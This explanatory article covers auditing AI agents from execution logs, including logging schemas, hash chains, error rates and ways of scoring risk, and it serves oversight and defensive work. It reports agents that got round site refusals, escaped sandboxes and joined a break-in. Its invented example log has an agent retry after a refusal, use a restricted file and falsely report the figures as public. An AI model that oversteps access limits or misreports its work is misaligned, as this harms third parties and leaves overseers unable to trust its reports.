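# Auditing AI agents from their execution logs: risk scores, explanations and calibration

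## What it means to audit an AI agent from its logs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell for running commands, a browser or a mail account. It makes a call, reads the result and chooses the next call until it treats the task as finished, which can take hundreds of steps. OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are a commercial example. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot is always on, has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, while the user sets its goals and decides what it may do on its own. Agents increasingly change things as well as look them up. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions,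 rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

The software around an agent can keep a log, or execution trace, of each run. The log is a series of records in time order. Each record is an instruction from the user, a piece of the reasoning the model writes before it acts, a tool call, the result of that call, or a message. Auditing an agent from its log means reading these records and judging whether the agent did harm or went beyond what the user had allowed. The auditor can be a person, but increasingly it is a second language model, called an LLM auditor, which many research papers call a monitor or a judge.

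### An invented log

The log in the table below is invented, including the false report at the end, but it loosely follows a real case. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. One agent was assigned to gather public figures on medical spending. According to The Indian Express, when the statistics site of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked one route, the agent tried another.

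| Record | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Tabulate public medicine spending, from public pages only |
| 2 | Tool call and result | The agent opens a page |
| 3 | Tool call and result | The agent requests a file and the site refuses |
| 4 | Reasoning | The agent notes that it will look for another route |
| 5 | Tool call and result | A second request returns a file marked "not for publication" |
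| 6 | Tool call | The agent enters the file's figures in its table |
| 7 | Message | The agent reports that all figures are public |

Somebody who saw only the finished table and the closing message would find nothing wrong with this run. Most of the records also look innocent on their own. In record 6, the agent copies numbers into a table, as the user asked. Record 7 is a false statement, but nobody could know that without records 5 and 6. The auditor therefore needs the whole sequence. The same is true of customers' traffic at a much larger scale. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, but its existing safeguards for customers whose data it does not keep examine each interaction separately.

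The trouble is in records 3 to 5. Trying again after a refusal is part of what makes an agent useful on long tasks, and it is not wrong in itself. Newer models also do it more. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, whereas a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to stay in. Chetan Arora, who works on software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should have treated the denial and the second attempt in the Medicare case as a red flag.

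In the invented log, the judgement is easy because the user wrote "from public pages only" in record 1. Without those words, the case would be less clear. The mark on the file would still count against the agent, but the auditor would have to guess how much the user cared. Arora thinks a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against, and he expects many organisations to roll out agents without ever writing that boundary down. That seems right, and it limits every method of auditing, since even a skilled auditor can't check a log against a rule that nobody made.

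An auditor that reads one run at a time could also miss a danger that arises only across a group of agents, even if it reads each run well. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Arora, none of them looked suspicious individually, and the danger emerged only at the level of the group.

### What the audit returns

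An LLM auditor can return a verdict, a risk score and an explanation, and many systems ask for only one or two of them.

The verdict is a category, usually just "harmful" or "harmless", and it depends on some list of what counts as harm. OpenAI has published anonymised summaries of the activity it found among its own agents, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists the kinds: bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting queries or commands into other systems, reaching the internals of running software, and "agent spam", OpenAI's name for agents posting material on other people's sites. Record 5 would probably count as bypassing access controls if the second request got around the refusal. If the site simply served the same file openly at another address, "bypass" is a stretch, though the agent still used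 a file that its instructions ruled out. A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish between these two cases.

A risk score may measure the probability that a run was harmful, or it may measure severity, which is how bad the harm was or would have been. For the invented log, an auditor could reasonably give a probability of 0.9 that the agent overstepped its instructions but a severity of only 3 out of 10, because a file of spending totals is much less sensitive than a file of patients' names. A score of "70 out of 100" is of little use unless the reader knows which quantity it measures. Calibration is the agreement between scores and what they are meant to measure. Whoever runs the audit then picks a threshold and flags any run whose score passes it. A flagged run is treated as harmful, which normally means that a person looks at it.

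The auditor writes the explanation in prose. For the invented log, the auditor might write that the site refused the agent's first request, and that the agent then looked for another route, obtained a file marked "not for publication", used its figures and described them as public. A reader can check each of those claims against a record in the log. If the auditor added that the agent used a stolen password, the explanation would be unfaithful to the log, since no record contains a password. A less visible problem is an explanation that is faithful to the log but unfaithful to the score. Every claim in it is accurate, but the score came from something it leaves out, such as the mere presence of the word "refused".

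OpenAI's handling of the July break-in suggests that even a good verdict needs a written explanation. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* recounts that the company first understood the episode primarily as a security issue, the compromise of a platform, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Nobody doubted at either point that the episode was serious, but the new explanation changed what needed to be fixed, because a patch can close a hole in a platform but a model that looks for holes needs different training or closer monitoring.

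### Before the action or after it

A blocking audit takes place before an action runs and can stop it. METR, a research organisation that studies AI safety, has described a basic version, summarised by The Indian Express, in which one AI system reviews each action the agent proposes. If it judges the action potentially harmful, it pauses the run and passes the case to a person. OpenAI lists a separate check of this sort among the protections for its dots, and its standing monitoring system can pause a session until the user has reviewed the case, as IT Brief New Zealand reports. METR found several ways for a per-action check to fail. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria or never reach the monitor. The monitor may also review the action and miss the problem, or it may flag the action and the human reviewer may wrongly clear it.

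An after-the-fact audit examines actions that the agent has already taken, either soon after each step or once the run is over. Suppose that both kinds of audit are applied to the invented log. At record 5, the blocking auditor must either stop the agent on suspicion or allow the second request, before the site has answered it. It can see the user's restriction, the refusal and the agent's stated plan to find another route, but not the words "not for publication", because the file has not arrived. The auditor that reads the finished log has a much easier job because it can see both the mark on the file and the false report, but by then the agent has the file. An audit made just after record 5 would be too late to prevent the download but early enough to keep the figures out of the table.

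Auditing an agent after the fact can take a long time. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to non-public historical bushfire data on a New South Wales government website, but the state only learned of it months later. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* attributes the delay to the amount of data OpenAI had to examine.

Some people think developers should restrict what agents can do, by sandboxing them or limiting their tools, instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that restrictions matter but argue that they work only against failures someone has predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. The invented log gives some support to each side. If the site had locked the file properly, the incident would have ended at record 3 without an auditor. But the site's owner controls the lock, so neither the agent's user nor its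 developer can count on it.

Auditing a run also differs from testing a model before its release. A tester sets a model many chosen tasks to estimate how it tends to behave. An auditor examines one run, on a task somebody really gave the agent, to determine what happened. A model with an excellent test record can still produce the invented log in one run, and the test record will not help anyone find out that it did.

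Testing an agent and auditing its logs overlap, because every test is itself a run and can leave a log. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, when the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. The model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only. A company that audited only the agents its customers use would not have examined those logs.

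### Why people cannot simply read the logs

After the break-in, OpenAI began to search its agents' past activity for similar episodes. The archive is about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), and the search costs more than $500,000 a day. Antipov (2026), in *50 петабайт улик*, relays OpenAI's estimate that one person would need about 66 million years to read it as plain English without a break. Models therefore filter the records first, and staff spend between 45 minutes and several days on each remaining case. Reuters reported that the company expects the review to take months. Antipov reports that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September 2026, though the company added that a warning does not in itself confirm a break-in or a leak of private data.

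Few organisations have archives of that size, but much smaller archives are also hard to audit. Srikumar and Nguyen take the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. In their view, a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would already cost too much to store and process, and the data is split among several companies that do not share it. Once a system flags a possible violation, someone who knows banking must still decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

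Companies therefore turn to LLM auditors, which can read far more than people can. Arora is wary of them because, he says, the overseeing model rarely gets clear and specific instructions on what to look for. His criticism is about how companies use these auditors, so how well a properly instructed one would do still has to be measured.

### Two error rates

An auditor that flags runs can miss a harmful run or flag a harmless one. The usual measures are the true-positive rate, the share of harmful runs that the auditor flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs that it flags. The table below uses invented numbers for an auditor that has examined 1,000 runs, 100 of them harmful.

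| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless runs (900) | 45 | 855 |

The true-positive rate is 80/100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is 45/900, or 5%. Each rate is computed from only one row of the table, so neither means much without the other. An auditor that flagged every run would have a true-positive rate of 100%, but it would be worthless because its false-positive rate would also be 100%. Lowering the threshold lets the auditor catch more of the 20 runs it missed, but usually also produces more false flags among the 900.

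The burden of a false flag depends on who has to clear it. If each review takes 45 minutes, the fastest that OpenAI's staff complete theirs, the 45 false flags in the table would take a person about 34 hours to clear. Srikumar and Nguyen describe cybersecurity analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the critical ones. They put burnout among staff in security operations centres at 71%. A high false-positive rate can therefore also hide harmful runs, since tired reviewers may dismiss correct flags along with the false ones.

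Calculating either rate also requires knowing which runs were harmful. Most people would agree on how to label the run in the invented log because of the wording of record 1. If the instruction were vaguer, two careful reviewers might well label the run differently, and part of the auditor's measured error would then be disagreement between people.

The error rates cover only the auditor's flags, so three questions remain about the rest of its output. The first is whether the scores are calibrated, so that nine in ten runs scored at 0.9 are harmful. The second is whether the explanation accurately describes both the records and what led the auditor to its score. The third is how much can be checked without relying on a model's judgement. For example, a short program could check that a refusal in record 3 came before the restricted file in record 5.

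## What the log must record, and why an agent's own report is not enough

A program can check whether a refusal came before access to a restricted file only if the log records the refusal. Developers choose what to log before the run begins, and an auditor can seldom make up for a bad choice later.

### Three kinds of record

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a schema for agent logs, which is a fixed list of the fields that each record must have. It divides records into three kinds:

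- Operational records cover the calls inside the agent's software: which method ran, with what arguments, for how long and with what result.
- Cognitive records cover the exchange with the language model, including prompts, answers, plans and any reasoning the model writes out.
- Contextual records cover dealings with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

Every record also has its own identifier, a timestamp, a type, and the identifiers of its run and of the operation within that run, so an auditor can connect a line of reasoning to the web request that followed it. AgentTrace wraps each of the agent's methods in code that writes one record when the method starts and another when it finishes or fails, so even a call that crashes halfway is recorded.

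In the invented seven-record log, an auditor without operational records could see traffic to the statistics site but not which tool sent it. Record 6, in which the agent enters figures in its table, might be missing, because that step need not involve any outside system.

Without contextual records, the auditor would still know that the agent called its download tool twice and that the second call succeeded. But the operational records hold only a summary of each result, so they could easily omit the refusal and the words "not for publication". The auditor would then have little evidence against the agent's claim that all the figures were public.

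Without cognitive records, the auditor would lose record 4, where the agent plans to look for another route, and would find it harder to tell a deliberate workaround from a routine retry. Prompts are also cognitive records, so record 1 might be lost too. That would probably be worse, because the remaining records show what the agent did but not what the user allowed.

AgentTrace can separate out the reasoning only when the model marks it off in its answer, and even then the reasoning is the model's own account of itself. A logging failure never stops the agent, which is sensible in a product but means an action can go ahead without leaving a record. AlSayyad and colleagues claim that the logging adds little delay, but they report no experiments.

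### Five conditions for a defensible verdict

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can defend a conclusion drawn from it. The failures in the last column of the table come from applying these conditions to the invented log.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a download but not which file |
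| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out the refusal and the retry |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent complied? | It lacks the user's restriction |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent but not whoever gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | Anyone with access can edit it unnoticed |

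Nian and colleagues attach measures to each condition. For action recoverability, they measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, separately from fidelity, the share of necessary fields kept for each action. Suppose the invented log showed all four tool calls but kept only the tool's name, out of four fields that an auditor needs for each call. Its coverage would be 100% and its fidelity 25%, so somebody who only counted records would think the log was complete.

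Checking a policy rule against a log can have three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant record, the result is always the third, however many records there are. They admit that this is not a deep theorem, but it means developers need to know which rules they will want to check before they decide what to log.

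A run counts as auditable when each measure passes a threshold, but the paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds. It also does not resolve how to reconcile such detailed logs with privacy law that requires companies to keep as little personal data as possible.

Nian and colleagues cite a scan that gives, at best, indirect evidence of how far existing agents are from meeting these conditions. A program that inspects source code without running it scanned six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The evidence is indirect because a tool can accept dangerous input and still log it correctly. The count may also include many false alarms. Only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier, and when a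 later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

There is stronger evidence that good logging adds little delay. Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call against rules before it runs. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a protected record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no more than about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the added delay. These measurements exclude the time a person spends reviewing a held call, and the delay would be much longer if an LLM auditor did the checking.

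Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. The attack result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that missed one attack in twenty would still have about a one-in-twelve chance of blocking all 48.

Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover when the log is gone. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the keys can later work out which agent wrote each part of a joint text. With four to six agents, it assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, the paper reports "agent-level attribution" of 21% to 24%, against at most about 4% for other methods. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if "agent-level attribution" means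 plain accuracy, the method did no better than guessing. The other methods scored well below chance, which suggests a stricter measure, but the paper does not define it.

Either way, the method works only if someone set up the keys before the run, and it can show who wrote a passage but not whether anyone broke a rule. The researchers who wrote the paper also built all three tools, and they have not yet fully audited any deployed system.

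### How a hash chain reveals editing

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence integrity: unprotected logs, append-only logs, logs with a hash chain, and logs with both a hash chain and digital signatures. AgentTrace's logs are append-only, while Aegis uses both a hash chain and signatures.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find two pieces of data with the same value. In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record's content and the previous record's hash. A toy version starts with the value 100. For each record, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record's content as a number, and keeps the last three digits.

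For example, a log might hold three records: the site's answer to a first request (403, the web code for "forbidden"), its answer to a second request (200, the code for success), and the number of figures the agent copied (12). The first hash is 7 × 100 + 403 = 1,103, which becomes 103. The second is 7 × 103 + 200 = 921, and the third is 7 × 921 + 12 = 6,459, which becomes 459.

Now somebody changes the first record from 403 to 200 to hide the refusal. An auditor recomputes the chain from the beginning and compares the results with the stored hashes.

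| Record | Content after the edit | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 200 (was 403) | 103 | 900 |
| Second answer | 200 | 921 | 500 |
| Figures copied | 12 | 459 | 512 |

None of the three stored hashes matches, although the editor changed only one record. Replacing the first hash with 900 would still leave the second wrong, so the editor would have to replace all three to hide the change.

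A determined editor can do exactly that, and with 900, 500 and 512 in place, the chain is consistent again. The auditor can detect the fraud only by comparing the last hash with a copy that the editor could not reach, or by checking a digital signature made with a key that the editor did not have. The same applies to records deleted from the end, because the first two records still form a valid chain without the third. A company that holds both the log and the signing key can rewrite the log undetected unless an outsider has kept a copy of the last hash.

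A hash chain also doesn't show whether a record was true when the software wrote it. If the software had recorded 200 for the refused request in the first place, every hash would match. If it had never recorded the refusal, the remaining records would form a valid chain with no visible gap. Record 7 in the invented log, where the agent falsely reports that all its figures are public, would also have a valid hash. Nian and colleagues add that signing an old log protects it only from the moment of signing, since somebody may have changed it before then.

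The EU's AI Act requires much less than this. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not mention reasoning records or protection against editing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not satisfy the article where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confused delegation or oversight. Under the amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the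 duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* describes as AI embedded in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

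### When the auditor reads reports instead of records

Auditors often have no log. If one company's agent prepares an order and another's fills it, both companies may be unwilling to share their records, leaving the auditor with only the agents' reports. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) measured how much the auditor loses without the log.

Arslan simulated a supply chain with six agents, which handled raw-material certification, manufacture, inspection, freight, delivery to a distributor and delivery to a shop. Each agent ran as a separate process, completed its step and filed a report that the other agents never saw. In half the runs, Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. All six agents used GPT-4.1 Mini in one set of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other.

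A different model, Qwen3-30B, was the LLM auditor and had to name the step where the defect entered. It read either the six reports or the raw documentation from the same run. The reports contained each agent's observations and conclusion, with the conclusion written as "Suspected origin: step N". In a later variant, Arslan deleted only the conclusions.

The table shows how often the auditor named the right step. The last two columns separate runs in which at least one agent had suspected the true step from runs in which none had.

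| Agents | The auditor read | All runs | An agent named the true step | No agent named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reports | 26.0% | 70.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reports without the clause | 35.5% | 55.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Raw documentation | 63.9% | 76.7% | 60.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reports | 63.2% | 80.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reports without the clause | 63.5% | 71.6% | 35.4% |
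| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Raw documentation | 63.3% | 69.1% | 69.4% |

The auditor's 4.1% is well below chance. Picking one of the five steps at random would have been right 20% of the time, and always blaming the step most often at fault in those runs would have scored 31%. The auditor did so badly because it relied on the agents' proposals. In 95% of runs, it named a step that some agent had already proposed. GPT-4.1 Mini's proposals were poor. When a document was missing, the model blamed the first step 95% of the time, wherever the defect was.

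Claude Haiku 4.5's agents were right more often, and over all runs the auditor did as well with their reports as with the raw documentation. The reports were the better source when an agent had named the true step. An average over all runs would hide the problem on that chain, because good suggestions offset bad ones.

The low 26.0% accuracy is partly due to the auditor's instructions, which stated that somebody had introduced a defect. With neutral instructions that allowed for the possibility of no defect, accuracy with the GPT-4.1 Mini reports rose to 38.2%.

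Arslan also used the neutral wording for runs without a defect. In these runs, the auditor passed on the agents' accusations more than it checked them. It accused nobody in the 7,996 runs where all the agents kept silent. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

### What deleting the conclusion gains and costs

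Deleting the clause stating the agents' conclusion raised accuracy by 41.2 points in the GPT-4.1 Mini runs where no agent had named the true step (95% confidence interval 35.3 to 46.9). It lowered accuracy by 14.7 points where an agent had named it (4.9 to 25.5). With Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy rose by 26.7 points in the first case and fell by 9.0 in the second. The clause evidently caused much of the loss in accuracy, but not all of it, since accuracy was still higher with raw documentation (60.3%) than with the shortened reports (45.2%).

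Whether to delete the clause therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong. Arslan writes the net effect on accuracy as

Δ = P(wrong) · Δ|wrong + P(correct) · Δ|correct

P(wrong) is the share of runs in which no agent named the true step, and Δ|wrong is the change in accuracy in those runs. The other two terms are the same quantities for runs in which an agent did name it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents were wrong in about 27% of runs, so the net effect of deletion is 0.27 × 26.7 − 0.73 × 9.0, or less than one point. With these figures, deletion breaks even when the agents are wrong about 25% of the time, which is why it made so little difference on that chain.

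For GPT-4.1 Mini, the break-even point is about 26%, and the agents were wrong in 59.5% of runs. The formula gives a net gain of roughly 18.6 points, but the overall accuracies in the table differ by only 9.5 points. The two calculations cannot use the same set of runs, because weighting 4.1% and 70.5% by their shares of the runs gives about 31%, not 26.0%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The formula is still arithmetically correct, but its inputs must come from the runs it is applied to.

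### Which results Arslan had planned

Arslan originally designed the experiment to test the hypothesis that agents report fewer problems when told that responsibility is shared, and that this effect grows as the six steps are split among more companies. Arslan registered the plan publicly before collecting the data. As a control, some agents received similar wording about documentation instead of responsibility. The data did not support the hypothesis. The estimated growth in the effect was 1.08 points for GPT-4.1 Mini (interval −3.05 to +5.22) and −1.29 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (−4.11 to +1.52). The registered statistical model failed to converge, but the intervals from the alternatives Arslan tried also included zero.

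That null result is the only confirmatory one. The comparison of reports with raw documentation was planned as a descriptive analysis, but Arslan had to change it. Under the plan, the auditor would read the messages passed between agents, but the finished system had none, so Arslan substituted the filed reports, including their conclusions. Arslan also ran two exploratory analyses, which were not in the registered plan. One split the results by whether an agent had named the true step, and the other tested the deletion of the clause.

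Although this finding was exploratory, it is unlikely to be a lucky result of trying many analyses. Arslan repeated the deletion with two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and then in a simulated software-delivery chain, each time fixing the protocol before collecting the data. Where the agents were wrong, accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 8.5 to 61.1 points. Stronger auditors were not always more independent. On the GPT-4.1 Mini reports without the clause, GPT-5 reached only 28.1%, compared with 45.2% for the weaker Qwen3-30B.

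The harm from deletion was less consistent. It was clear for both stronger auditors on GPT-4.1 Mini's reports, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5's, and there was no clear harm in the software chain. Arslan thinks the software reports contained enough other evidence for the auditor to find the fault unaided. Both settings were simulations, so the size of the gain and the harm in a real company is unknown.

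Arslan suggests putting agents' observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a company can withhold the conclusions from the auditor and still show them to people who find them useful. In the invented log, the auditor would get records 1 to 6 first, and record 7 only after reaching its own verdict. It would eventually need record 7 because the false report is part of what the agent did wrong. Arslan's agents were mostly making honest mistakes about where a fault lay, and an auditor may do no better with an agent that was covering up a fault of its own.

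## How a log is turned into a risk score

An auditor must reduce each log to a number before ranking logs or comparing them with a threshold. Several quite different numbers are called "risk scores".

### Severity, probability and confidence

Besides severity and probability, an auditor can report its confidence, which is how sure it is of its own estimate. People often confuse confidence with probability. Suppose the invented seven-record log is complete but its instruction is vague, and the auditor puts the probability that the agent overstepped at 0.5. The auditor has seen every record, so its estimate is unlikely to change. Now suppose the instruction is clear but records 3 to 5 are missing, and the auditor again answers 0.5. Finding the missing records would probably move this estimate close to 0 or 1, so the auditor's confidence should be much lower than in the first case.

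Multiplying severity by probability gives the expected harm, which is useful for sorting a queue but can be the same for very different risks. A breach of severity 3 with probability 0.9 and a breach of severity 10 with probability 0.27 both have an expected harm of 2.7, even though the first is almost certainly a minor offence and the second is probably a false alarm but might be a catastrophe.

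Some auditors combine different quantities in a single score from the start. In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several language models for one "risk_score" between 0 (clearly safe) and 1 (clearly unsafe), with values in between for "uncertainty or emerging risk". A score of 0.5 could therefore mean either that the model was unsure or that it was quite sure the run had begun to go wrong.

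### Adding up broken rules

The simplest method needs no language model. sentosa-ai's *troy*, an open-source program, takes a log and a list of rules. Each rule has a weight and a condition written in Python, which is true when the agent has broken the rule. The program tests every condition at every step, and a condition can also refer to earlier or later steps. One of the example rules, with a weight of 50, looks for a step that handles personal data followed by a call to an external system. The score is

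risk score = min(100, sum of the weights of the violated rules)

The table applies three invented rules to the invented log.

| Rule | Broken at | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Do not ask again after a refusal | Record 5 | 20 |
| Do not use restricted material | Record 6 | 40 |
| Do not describe restricted material as public | Record 7 | 30 |

The score is 90. Without explicit weights, each rule would have had the default weight of 10, and the same log would have scored 30. The score is closest to a severity, and is not a probability or a confidence. But it reflects how serious the rule writer considered each rule in advance, not how much damage this agent did.

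Anyone can repeat the method and get the same answer, or easily rescore an old log under new rules. But the scores can be misleading. In troy, a rule's severity label is separate from its weight, so a rule labelled "critical" adds only 10 points if nobody sets the weight. The program also silently skips any condition that causes an error, so a broken rule looks the same as one the agent obeyed. Read literally, the formula counts each violated rule only once, so an agent gets the same score whether it leaks one file or fifty.

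*AgentHER* (2026), a method for relabelling failed runs, uses a cruder capped sum. Its rule-based mode starts at 0.3 and adds 0.1 for each keyword it matches, up to 1.0. Seven matches therefore give the maximum, regardless of what the words mean in context.

### Rating severity against a rubric

An LLM auditor can read the whole log and score it against a rubric, a written scale that describes what each score means. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) describes a detailed prompt for doing this with coding agents. The prompt is about 281 lines long and covers one kind of failure at a time, such as exposed credentials or unauthorised deletions. The model first summarises the context, then separates what the agent did from what the user pasted in, then lists every suspicious instance with quotations. It chooses a severity from 1 to 10 only after completing these steps.

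Apollo Research removed parts of the prompt to find out which ones mattered. The test used 1,094 logs and three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the full prompt, the models' scores differed from the reference scores by 0.975 points on average. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.827.

| Part removed | Change in average error | Change in rank correlation |
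|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Severity rubric | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Lists of acceptable and unacceptable conduct | −0.028 | +0.005 |

Apollo Research treats changes of less than about 0.04 in the error and 0.05 in the correlation as noise. So without the rubric, the models still put the logs in much the same order but gave them scores that were too high or too low. This would matter to someone who reviews every log scored 7 or above, but hardly to someone who wants to read the worst 50. The rubric's effect may be partly circular, because the reference scores came from a group of language models that used the same rubric.

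Shortening the prompt saves money on every log, but it increased the error. Rewriting the prompt tersely, to 45% of its original length, added 0.044 to the error, while deleting parts to reach a similar length added between 0.16 and 0.19.

Suppose the rubric gives 1 to a run with no problem, 3 to a broken instruction with little damage, 6 to exposed sensitive data and 10 to a catastrophe. An auditor would reasonably give the invented log a 3, because the file held spending totals. This is consistent with the log's score of 90 out of 100 under the rules, because the agent broke every rule on the list but did little harm.

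Severity scales also differ in what they count as severe. Apollo Research grades an exposed credential by how many people could reach it, because wider exposure makes misuse more likely. The severity grade therefore includes a probability, which is hard to avoid when the harm has not happened yet. The scale in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) runs from 0 to 10 and lists wrong output as low severity but rate limits as medium. It seems to measure inconvenience to the operator more than harm to other people.

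The score also depends on how much of the log the auditor receives. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), the judge receives one line for each tool call, with the tool's name, a summary of the arguments and whether the call succeeded. It rates the worst outcome the agent caused, from L0 to L6. That format would remove the words "not for publication" and the false report from the invented log, leaving little to justify a rating above L0. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that shortens logs more selectively. It uses rules to mark signs of failure, fits the log within a fixed length limit and then sends it to a single model with a rubric.

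### Judging each action separately

A third approach classifies each action, for example as "allow" or "block". Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes Anthropic's auto mode, which monitors its Claude Code agents, as working this way. An audit that blocks actions during a run can use each classification immediately, but an audit done after the run also needs a rule for combining the classifications into one flag for the whole run.

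Suppose an auditor labels each action in the invented log "fine", "suspicious" or "violation", taking the earlier records into account. It might label records 2 and 3 fine and record 5 suspicious, because the agent got a restricted file but had not yet used it. It would probably label records 6 and 7 violations. A rule that requires one violation would then flag the run at record 6, while a rule that requires three would not flag it.

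Categories are easy to act on, but they don't show how serious a violation is. An agent that copied patients' names into its table would get the same two violations. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), which compares 16 models as auditors, favours a severity scale for finished logs, partly because the user can move the threshold afterwards. With a yes-or-no verdict, whoever wrote the auditor's instructions has already set the threshold.

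### Reading risk from a model's activations

The TRACES system does not ask a model for a score in words. An observer model, separate from the agent, reads the log, and the software takes the observer's internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its next word, at each of the agent's actions. A small network compresses these activations and compares them with eight patterns that it learned from other logs. A second network keeps a running summary of the results and of how they change from step to step. After each step t, it outputs

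q_t = P(the run ends up unsafe | steps 1 to t)

Because q_t is a probability about the end of the run, it could rightly be high after record 4 of the invented log, where the agent plans to find another route but has not yet done anything wrong.

Li and colleagues train the networks on logs with a single label for each whole run, "safe" or "unsafe". The training lowers the score at every step of a safe run. For an unsafe run, it raises the score mostly at the later steps, because the early steps may look the same as those of a safe run.

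The tests used two collections of logs. ATBench has 1,000 runs, about half of them unsafe, with an average of nine turns. ASSEBench has 1,476 safety runs and 817 security runs. The table gives results on ATBench. "Early ranking" is the chance that a random unsafe run scores higher than a random safe one, averaged over readings taken after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the steps. Random guessing would give 50%.

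| Auditor | Accuracy | Unsafe runs caught | Caught before the last step | Early ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACES with Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | 91.9% | 41.4% | 77.9% |
| TRACES with Qwen3-4B | 83.0% | 93.9% | 47.5% | 82.2% |
| AgentDoG with Llama 3.1 8B | 82.5% | 73.7% | 54.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 51.5% | 80.0% | 54.5% | 55.0% |

TRACES shows a large gain in early ranking, but its gain in accuracy over AgentDoG, a language model fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe", is much less certain. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the runs for testing, so three percentage points on ATBench amount to six runs. TRACES also flagged fewer than half of the unsafe runs before the last step. Results were best on the security part of ASSEBench, where accuracy reached 97.6%.

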